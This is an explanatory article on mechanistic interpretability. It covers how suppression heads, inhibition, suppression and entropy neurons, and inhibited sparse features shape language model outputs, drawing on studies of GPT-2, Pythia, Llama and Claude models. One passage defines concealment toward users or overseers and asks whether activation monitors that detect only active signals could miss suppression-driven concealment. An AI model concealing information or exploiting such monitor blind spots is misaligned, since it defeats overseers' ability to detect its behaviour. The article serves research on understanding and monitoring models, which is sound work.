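# Suppression, inhibition and absent activations in explaining language model behavior

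## How a model's output is added up, and four ways something can be absent

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). On each run, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how the numbers inside the network lead to those scores. The parts that activate are the easiest to study, but the output also depends on parts that lower the score of a token other parts have raised, and on parts that keep others from activating. Some information the network computes never reaches its output.

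### A score built by addition

Most current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Layers take their input from the stream and add their results to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information along different directions.

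After the last layer the network compares the stream with one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Its value is the token's logit. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum as well, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out component by component. With u for the token's unembedding vector:

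logit = (starting vector · u) + Σ (each attention head's output · u) + Σ (each MLP layer's output · u)

The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP layers. Each term in the formula is one component's direct effect on the token. It is positive when the component's output points along u, negative when it points against u, and zero when the two are at right angles. Transformers rescale the stream before using it, so the terms add up exactly only if we treat the final scaling factor as a constant. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

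McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, use a prompt that makes a convenient example: "All's fair in love and". Early components of GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, favor a repeat of "love", while the right continuation is "war". Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the contributions to the logit of "love" are these:

| Component | Full sum | Positive parts only |
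|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | +5 | +5 |
| Suppression head | −3 | left out |
| Everything else | +1 | +1 |
| Logit of "love" | +3 | +6 |

Suppose also that the only other possible token is "war", with a logit of +4. The full sum gives "love" a probability of 27% and "war" 73%. A reader who adds up only the positive parts would give "love" 88% and predict the wrong word.

A negative number in such a table is meaningful only relative to the numbers for other tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a component that subtracts 3 from every logit has no effect on them. Subtracting 3 from the logit for "love" changes its probability relative to "war" exactly as much as adding 3 to the logit for "war" would. The two changes differ only in how they affect other tokens. Researchers therefore often measure the difference between two logits instead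 of a single logit.

### Heads, neurons and features

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It first assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one; the weights are never negative and add up to 1. It then transforms the vectors at those positions with a fixed matrix and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes these two steps as where a head attends and what it transmits. Because the weights are never negative, only the second step can introduce a minus sign. In the example, a copying head and a suppression head might both place nearly all their weight on "love". Their attention maps would then look the same, even though the copying head writes along the unembedding vector of "love" and the suppression head writes against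 it.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. In an older design, the function replaces every negative number with zero, so activations are never negative. A strongly active neuron still lowers a token's logit if its output vector points against that token. Many current models, as Zhang and colleagues note, use gated neurons, which have an additional matrix. In these neurons, a second number multiplies the first, and the product can be positive or negative. The sign of the activation therefore does not by itself show whether the neuron supports or inhibits a token.

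Many neurons are active for several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to pull those directions apart. Its encoder turns a vector of the model's recorded activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while keeping the nonzero entries few and small. Each entry corresponds to a learned feature, which has a direction in the model's activations and its own activation on each input. The reconstruction is incomplete, and Ferrando and colleagues cite a measurement in which the error made up between 1 and 15 percent of the variance.

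Researchers still use neurons as well as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. With either unit, a sparse description is readable because the researcher can ignore whatever is near zero.

### Reading activations and changing them

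A recording of activations contains the numbers from one run for the stream at each layer, the output of each head, and the activation of each neuron or feature. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches interpretability techniques to non-experts, divides them into those that read such numbers and those that change them. Reading the numbers shows what a model represents, while changing one and observing the output shows what the model uses.

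The logit lens is a reading technique that applies the final comparison with the unembedding vectors to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. If the suppression head in the example acts last, the lens gives "love" a logit of +6 just before that head and +3 just after it. Another reading technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on recorded vectors to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The probe finds a direction that separates the two groups, and the researcher then tests it on new examples. High accuracy means that the property can be read off the vectors, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that it is not evidence that the model uses the property, and a probe with enough training may learn the task itself.

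The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Zeroing the suppression head raises "love" from +3 to +6. If the head contributes −0.5 on an average prompt, replacing its output with that average raises "love" to +5.5. Both figures hold only if the rest of the network behaves as before, but later components sometimes compensate for the ablation, an effect known as self-repair. Zeroing can also push the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

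Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues run one sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum, then copy the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run. The output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at that state, so its top-ranked word did not match the answer the state produced.

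Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the stream during a run, or subtracts one. Subtracting enough of a positive-sentiment direction, for instance, yields text with negative sentiment. A successful intervention shows that the output depends on what the researcher changed, but it may not show how. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the same effect may fit several accounts of what a component does. If the score for "love" rises after a head is ablated, that head may have lowered the score directly, or it may have suppressed another component that promotes the word.

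### Four meanings of "absent"

When someone looks for a signal in a model and does not find it, "absent" can mean four things, and each looks different in a recording.

*An active component writes a negative contribution.* This happens to "love" in the example. The word is missing from the output even though the copying heads and the suppression head all have large outputs. The size of those outputs doesn't show which contributions are negative. To find the sign, one has to multiply each output by the unembedding vector of "love". McDougall and colleagues use "negative heads" for heads that mainly reduce confidence in particular tokens, and "copy suppression" for the main function of such heads in GPT-2 Small. They warn that attribution methods that look only for positive components may miss negative heads.

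Whether a signal appears absent also depends on where it is recorded. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading what another component wrote and writing its negative. If one component adds 5 along some direction and a later one adds −5, a recording of the stream after both shows zero along that direction, even though recordings of the two components show strong signals.

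*An inhibitor holds a unit at zero.* *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with sparse features and graphs which features drive which on a given prompt. It treats the input to each feature as a sum, and the feature activates only if that sum passes a threshold. For example, a feature with a threshold of zero might receive +4 from one source and −6 from another, the inhibitor. The sum is −2, so the activation is 0. The recording shows a zero for this feature, while the active feature that caused it appears elsewhere, under a different label. If the inhibitor becomes inactive, the sum rises to +4 and the feature activates, which is called release from inhibition.

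Such zeros can determine a model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a group of "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns a familiar name. An explanation of why the model answers then has to include features with an activation of zero, which the graphs leave out by default. Saving the sum before the threshold would help a little, since −2 differs from 0, but it would not show that the −2 came from a large positive input and a larger negative one.

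*Nothing drove the unit.* During a question about basketball, the inputs to a feature for medieval armor are all near zero, and so is their sum. The recording shows 0, the same number as for the inhibited feature. Presumably the vast majority of zeros arise this way. Ameisen and colleagues count on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, while the largest set they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. Finding the few inhibited features therefore means searching through tens of millions of identical values.

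An intervention can distinguish an inhibited feature from an undriven one when their recorded activations are the same. Removing the inhibitor raises the inhibited feature to 4 and leaves the undriven one at 0. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a feature that receives +0.1 and −6 is strictly speaking inhibited, but removing the inhibition would hardly matter. A missing concept also does not always come with low activation. Some units are more active when a concept is missing than when it is present, which *What is Missing?* (2026) calls encoded absence.

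*Information is present in one place but does not reach the answer.* Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assign different values to two names, continue with filler text, and then ask for the first name's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often chose a wrong value from the list of candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues express the gap as the ratio of the information about the right answer in the output to that in the internal state. A ratio near zero means that the internal state contains the answer but the output does not reflect it.

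A state can contain an answer and contribute nothing to it. This happens, for example, when the stream separates two possible answers along a direction at right angles to the difference between their unembedding vectors. A probe that reads along that direction will be accurate, but the contribution to the logit difference is exactly zero. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents a mismatch of this sort during training. The internal states of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output expressed it. In the smaller Pythia-1B, the output step from later in training predicted text from early-training states better than the early output step did, so the information was there before the network could express it.

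Gaps of this kind are common, and most seem to have ordinary explanations. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B labeled the capabilities that a query requires and got all three labels right for 94.02% of queries. The model got 68.04% right when the prompt asked for the labels and gave four examples. The probe was right and the model's stated answer wrong for 29.6% of queries, and the reverse was true for 3.6%. The comparison favors the probe, which is trained for exactly this task, and the result gives no evidence that a component blocks the answer. Karim and colleagues trace many of the failures in the filler-text experiment to a bias toward recent values. When they repeated the correct assignment near the question, with 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 right answers in 400 to 399.

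The term "unused information" therefore describes an outcome, which a suppression head, an inhibited feature or a misaligned readout could cause. Similarly, "withholding" means only that a model does not give an answer it represents internally, whatever the reason. "Concealment" is a narrower term for withholding or disguising something in a way that keeps a user or an overseer from learning it. One proposed safeguard against concealment is an activation monitor, which reads a model's activations during a run and raises an alarm when a chosen signal is strong. Can a monitor that detects only active signals miss behavior that suppression drives, including concealment?

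## Attention heads that lower the probability of a token

Much of what researchers know about suppression in language models comes from studying how they complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small makes this choice to a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behavior. In this circuit, S-inhibition heads make later heads attend less to "John", while negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", even though that is the correct answer.

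### The indirect object circuit

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names and measured the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

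To find the heads behind this preference, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only one route through the network. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run only on the direct route to the logits, so that the other heads behaved as before. If the logit difference fell, the head had been favoring the right name. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 caused a large drop. The difference rose when they patched L10H7 or L11H10, which removed information about the two original names from the head's output.

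L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 are name movers. On average they place 59% of their attention on the indirect object, and they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues then traced backward to find out why these heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and copy the position of the first "John" to the second. S-inhibition heads move this information to the last token, "to", where the name movers then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

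Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the negative name movers and a group of backup heads. With the model's other heads ablated, this circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they ablated further heads in both the simpler circuit and the model, the results clearly diverged. An explanation can therefore reproduce a model's behavior closely and still omit the heads that lower the correct answer's probability. The 26-head circuit was also incomplete, since a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09.

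### Redirecting attention or lowering a logit

A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector from the residual stream at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A component can therefore reduce a head's attention to a token by changing the head's query.

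The S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend from the last token to the second "John", and their output at the last token becomes part of the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched only that route, the name movers shifted attention back to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads transmit both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect.

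Inhibition can lower the logit of "John" without any negative contribution to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover adds 10 times its attention weight to the logit of each name. With equal attention, it adds 5 to both "Mary" and "John". If inhibition shifts the weights to 0.9 for "Mary" and 0.1 for "John", it adds 9 to "Mary" and 1 to "John". The logit of "John" is then 4 lower than with equal attention, although every contribution is still positive.

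Negative name movers attend to names as name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the probability of those names. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed the vector for each name through a head's fixed matrix, reversed the sign of the result, and looked at which tokens it favored. For the negative name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

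| | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 Small | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Word they mainly attend to | Second "John" | "Mary" |
| What their output changes | Queries of the name movers | Logit of "Mary" |
| Name they work against | "John", the wrong answer | "Mary", the right answer |

The name "S-inhibition" makes it easy to confuse a head's direct effect on a token's logit with its net effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 described the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position. That is roughly their net effect, but they have little direct effect on the logit. The large direct effects come from a few heads in the last layers.

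Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the signal from S-inhibition heads to the name mover L9H9 occupies very few directions in the residual stream. They split each head's output matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction, and calculated from the weights how strongly L9H9's attention depends on each part. The dependence was notably stronger for one or two parts of each S-inhibition head. Deleting the strongest part of a single head generally reduced L9H9's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14%, although deleting the one in L7H3 had little effect.

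They then replaced a head's output with chosen points along its line. Moving one way made L9H9 avoid whichever name came first, and moving the other way made it avoid whichever came second. This part of the signal therefore encodes a position, so a probe for "John" would probably fail even when the signal was keeping "John" out of the answer.

The same heads are active in ordinary text, mainly in lists. At the end of "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues built a task around this, in which a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. GPT-2 Small got 64% right with three objects. Setting the inhibition signal according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy to 86%. They also found one inhibition head in Pythia-160M, L6H6, which acts on the mover head L9H5.

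### Copy suppression, step by step

The negative name movers are harder to explain, because lowering the right answer seems to serve no purpose. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and found a pattern that is not specific to names. In "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

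1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love". The stream at "and" now points partly along the unembedding vector of "love".
2. L10H7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word.
3. The head's output matrix turns the vector at "love" into one that points against the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers its logit.

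In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. L10H7 therefore attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. In other text, the same steps remove errors. After "A university in Beijing", for instance, earlier components wrongly predict "Beijing" again, when the text continues with "Northeastern".

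McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. From them, they sampled cases in which removing the head made the prediction worse. They counted a case as copy suppression if the repeated word was among the model's ten most likely predictions when the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

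The pattern also accounts for anti-induction, which researchers had described separately. When a sequence repeats, as in "A B ... A", induction heads raise the logit of "B" and anti-induction heads lower it. McDougall and colleagues found that, across several model families, heads with a strong anti-induction effect on random repeated tokens also tended to lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks might have concluded that the head was specialized for it.

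### Evidence from the weights

Experiments on prompts cover only the words in those prompts. McDougall and colleagues also examined L10H7's weights, which let them test almost every token in the vocabulary without running the model on text. Let E be the matrix of token vectors after the first MLP layer, U the unembedding matrix, and W_OV the head's output matrix. The product

U · W_OV · E

is a table with one row and one column for every token. Each column lists what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that column's token. The diagonal entries therefore show what attending to a token does to that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. In actual text, among pairs where the head gave an earlier word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time.

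A second table describes where the head attends. It uses W_QK, the matrix that turns a query vector and a key vector into an attention score:

U · W_QK · E

Here the query is a token's unembedding vector, which represents a position where the model is predicting that token. The key is the vector of an earlier token. For 95.72% of tokens, the query scored highest with the key for the same token, so a prediction of "love" directs the head's attention to an earlier "love".

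L10H7 seems to respond to the word the model is predicting rather than the word it has just read. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might instead have been matching the current word with an earlier copy. To test this, the researchers replaced the unembedding vectors in the query with the vectors of words at the current position, and the match became much weaker.

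Many of the tokens that the head suppresses least are function words such as "of", "the" and "to", which recur constantly in text. The head also suppresses variants of earlier words. In 42% of the word pairs from actual text, the earlier word was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the earlier word, such as "prison" when the text had "prisons".

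### What the 76.9% figure measures

To measure how much of L10H7's behavior this account explains, McDougall and colleagues reduced the head to copy suppression alone. They split its output into one vector for each earlier word. They kept the vectors for only the 5% of words in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They then cut each remaining vector down to the part that pointed against its word's unembedding vector.

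They then compared the model's output probabilities before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the change, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For comparison, they replaced the head's entire direct effect with its average and measured the divergence again:

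effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the reduced head ÷ divergence with the head averaged out)

The result was 76.9%. If averaging out the head changes the output by 100 units on this measure, substituting the reduced head changes it by 23.1. The figure describes one head's direct effect on the output of one model, not how often the head suppresses copying or its share of the suppression in GPT-2 Small.

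The percentage also depends on the measure. The reduced head accounted for 82% of the effect when McDougall and colleagues used the average change in the model's prediction error, but only 45% when they ignored the sign of each change, so that improvements and deteriorations could not cancel out. L10H7 made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. It had the highest score on the KL measure, but many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%, so a score above 50% is not by itself good evidence of copy suppression.

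Step 2, where the head attends to the earlier word, is the least understood. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention scores using only the part of the stream that lay along each word's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after they included variants of each word and fitted a correction for every token in the vocabulary. A part of the stream at right angles to the predicted word's unembedding vector therefore helps to direct the head's attention, but they do not know what it represents. They also cannot explain precisely when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

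### Why a model might benefit from such a head

Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives one of them a probability of 90%. Raising this to 99% reduces the penalty by about 0.10 if that token is correct, but increases it by 2.30 if it is wrong. The increase therefore lowers the average penalty only if the token is correct more than 96% of the time. If copying in earlier layers raises the probability of copied words too far, a head that lowers it can reduce the average penalty, even though the head also lowers the probability of the right answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

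Measurements of calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, support this account. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens and make GPT-2 Small more overconfident. L10H7 is the clearest example of a head that does the opposite. Removing its direct effect was enough to reverse the direction of the model's overall miscalibration. McDougall and colleagues describe this as a change from overconfidence to underconfidence, which seems inconsistent with their finding that the head reduces overconfidence.

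Better calibration may be a side effect. The head may have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, which tends to make the model predict the word it has just read. The shared matrix cannot fully explain copy suppression, since a weaker form also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. The exceptions for function words fit all three explanations.

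### Copying develops before suppression

One way to test these accounts is to examine the model during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used saved training checkpoints of Pythia models. Early on, the models came to prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong one. The 160-million-parameter model reached its low point after 2,000 training steps, when it gave the right name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its general prediction error fell throughout this period. Nine further training runs, with changes to the random seed, data order or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

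Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that worsened the preference at the low point. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference in every model they tested. To check that the heads were copying, they left the text unchanged but altered the information the heads received from the first "John" to represent another name. The heads then favored the new name.

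They also identified the head that contributed most to suppressing the repeated name once training had finished, and traced its behavior back through earlier checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head was L8H9. When accuracy was lowest, it placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it placed 85% there. Finally, they copied the head's fully trained weights into the model from the point of lowest accuracy and left everything else unchanged.

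| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's attention to second "John", low point | 0.0088 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Same, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Head's output along the "John" direction, low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Same, end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Logit difference at low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference with transplanted head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
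| Share of total improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

The transplant reversed the average preference at all three model sizes. Much of the later improvement therefore depends on what this head learned. Other components also contribute, because when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with its average at the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model still chose correctly on 78% of prompts.

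These Pythia heads differ from the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small because they lower the probability of the wrong name. They fit the general pattern of copy suppression, since other heads copy "John" and a head that develops later lowers its probability. However, the measurements in the table do not show that the prediction of "John" directs the head's attention. Copying developing before suppression fits the idea that suppression forms to correct crude copying, but it also fits the calibration account, because a model has to copy before it can copy too confidently. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying comes first.

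Related reversals appeared in two GPT-2 training runs and in the open model OLMo-1B, but Dahiya and Blondin established the detailed account only for the three Pythia models in the table. Earlier, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that copy suppression heads emerge after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024).

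### Larger and newer models

Few studies examine suppression heads in larger models, and none discussed here traces copy suppression through a frontier model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) noted a lack of systematic work on how anti-induction emerges. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their effects were much weaker than in GPT-2 Small. On the indirect object task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into positive and negative groups. The researchers suggest that models with more heads divide the task among them, and that these models may solve it differently.

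*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) used prompts containing a false statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" or recall "Apple". In GPT-2 Small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against the false answer. Both attended mainly to the false word itself. GPT-2 Small gave the true answer only 4.13% of the time, and ablating both heads reduced this to 0.65%.

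The heads suppress copying in general, and they help with facts only when the word to copy is false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these results mean that the heads promote true answers. It used prompts that contained true statements and found that strengthening the heads could suppress the correct answer as well. The heads' effects also vary by subject matter, especially in Pythia-6.9B, the larger of the two models tested.

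Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. One head, L27H20, contributed heavily to the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. No small group of heads had the role that L10H7 and L11H10 have in GPT-2 Small. If this pattern holds in larger models, ablating heads one at a time may reveal little, because each head would account for only a small part of the suppression.

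Newer models can also lower an answer's score by removing support for it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71% of the time. They did so more often when they had been more confident in that answer.

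Yoon and colleagues then examined versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 on questions where negation did change the answer. Several heads that normally attend to "Spain" and support "Madrid" attended to "Spain" less when the question contained "not". Their contribution to "Madrid" shrank, while other components promoted an alternative such as "Paris". When the researchers restored what these heads normally take from "Spain", the preference for "Madrid" increased again. This resembles the effect of the S-inhibition heads more than copy suppression, because weaker attention reduces the support for "Madrid". A search for heads that write against "Madrid" could miss this mechanism.

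## Neurons and features that switch other signals off

MLP neurons can also lower a token's logit, and in GPT-2 and Pythia models many of these neurons are in the last few layers. Other neurons reduce the output of an attention head or shrink the differences between all logits. Sparse features can keep one another at zero. In the clearest example, this suppression affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person or says it doesn't know.

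### Suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights to find neurons that reappear across training runs. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and found that 1 to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other versions, active on the same inputs. These universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

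Gurnee and colleagues calculated a neuron's direct effect on every logit from its output vector and the unembedding matrix. A suppression neuron has almost no direct effect on most logits but strongly lowers those of a few related tokens. One such neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Another lowers those of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years. Prediction neurons instead raise the logits of a set of related tokens. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

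Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onward, until a sudden shift toward suppression neurons at the very end. All five versions of GPT-2 medium show this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same one. GPT-2's shared input and output matrix therefore probably does not cause the pattern.

Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. The neuron that suppresses years, for example, tends to activate just before a year. Someone who labeled it from the text that activates it would probably call it a year neuron and miss that it makes years less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. The model has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set, and if their errors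 are partly independent, their combined estimate will be better calibrated than any one of them. Like the similar calibration account of copy suppression, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons emerge early in training and mostly persist, especially in later layers. Zeroing their outputs changed the models' predictions. This experiment covered universal neurons of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from suppression neurons.

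### Turning an attention head off

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to transmit still has to attend to something. Heads often attend to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that comes before the text. The vector a head transmits from this marker is the same for every prompt and usually small. In one version of GPT-2 medium, the median head's vector for the marker was 19.4 times shorter than its average vector for other tokens.

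Attention to the marker can therefore act as an off switch. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the total weight left for the other tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.1, though their weights stay in the same proportion to one another. The head's output then shrinks to about an eighth of its former size, ignoring the small contribution from the marker itself.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appear to control this switch. One of them, neuron 3594 in layer 4, affects head L5H0 in the next layer. When they deleted the neuron's contribution from the input of that head alone, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. The neuron had been inhibiting the head by raising its attention score for the marker. A recording of the head would show only a weak output, not the cause, which is a strongly active neuron one layer earlier.

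### Neurons that change confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also noticed an odd neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, L23.945. It had the 15th largest weights of any neuron in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Training penalized large weights, so the neuron presumably did something useful. Because it was in the last layer, it could only do so by changing the output.

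When the researchers raised the neuron's activation, the model spread its probability over more tokens, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such neurons work. Entropy neurons change the final scaling factor, which the formula for direct effects treats as a constant. Before the model compares the residual stream with the unembedding vectors, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron makes the stream vector longer by writing in a direction whose dot product with every unembedding vector is close to zero. The added length increases the divisor, so normalization shrinks the whole stream,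 including the part that determines the logits.

In an invented example, the stream has length 3, and after normalization the leading token's logit is 2 higher than its only rival's, which gives it a probability of 88%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream, with no direct effect on either logit. The stream's length becomes 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², so normalization shrinks the original part to three-fifths of its earlier size. The difference between the logits falls from 2 to 1.2, and the leading token's probability falls to 77%.

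This works only if the model has directions that barely affect any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small by ranking the directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream according to how much the unembedding matrix scales them. The scaling drops sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction. All the entropy neurons they identified write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after the drop.

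Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether entropy neurons produce their effect through normalization. They replaced the activation of each of six entropy neurons and 100 random ones with its average, and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, once with normalization responding as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value. The two measurements differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. In some cases, only a small fraction of an entropy neuron's effect remained when the divisor could not change. An attribution method that treats the divisor as a constant would therefore miss most of what these neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

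When a passage repeats earlier text, induction heads predict the continuation with high confidence, and entropy neurons reduce that confidence. As with copy suppression, this helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases, still unexplained, in which raising an entropy neuron's activation made the output less spread out instead of more.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the model's prediction toward or away from the one it would make from token frequencies alone.

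### Why the sign of an activation matters

GPT-2's neurons use a function whose output is almost never far below zero. A strongly active neuron therefore has a positive activation, and its output vector shows which tokens it supports and which it lowers. Gated neurons don't allow this shortcut. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write what one such neuron adds to the stream as

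Swish(g · x) × (v · x) × w

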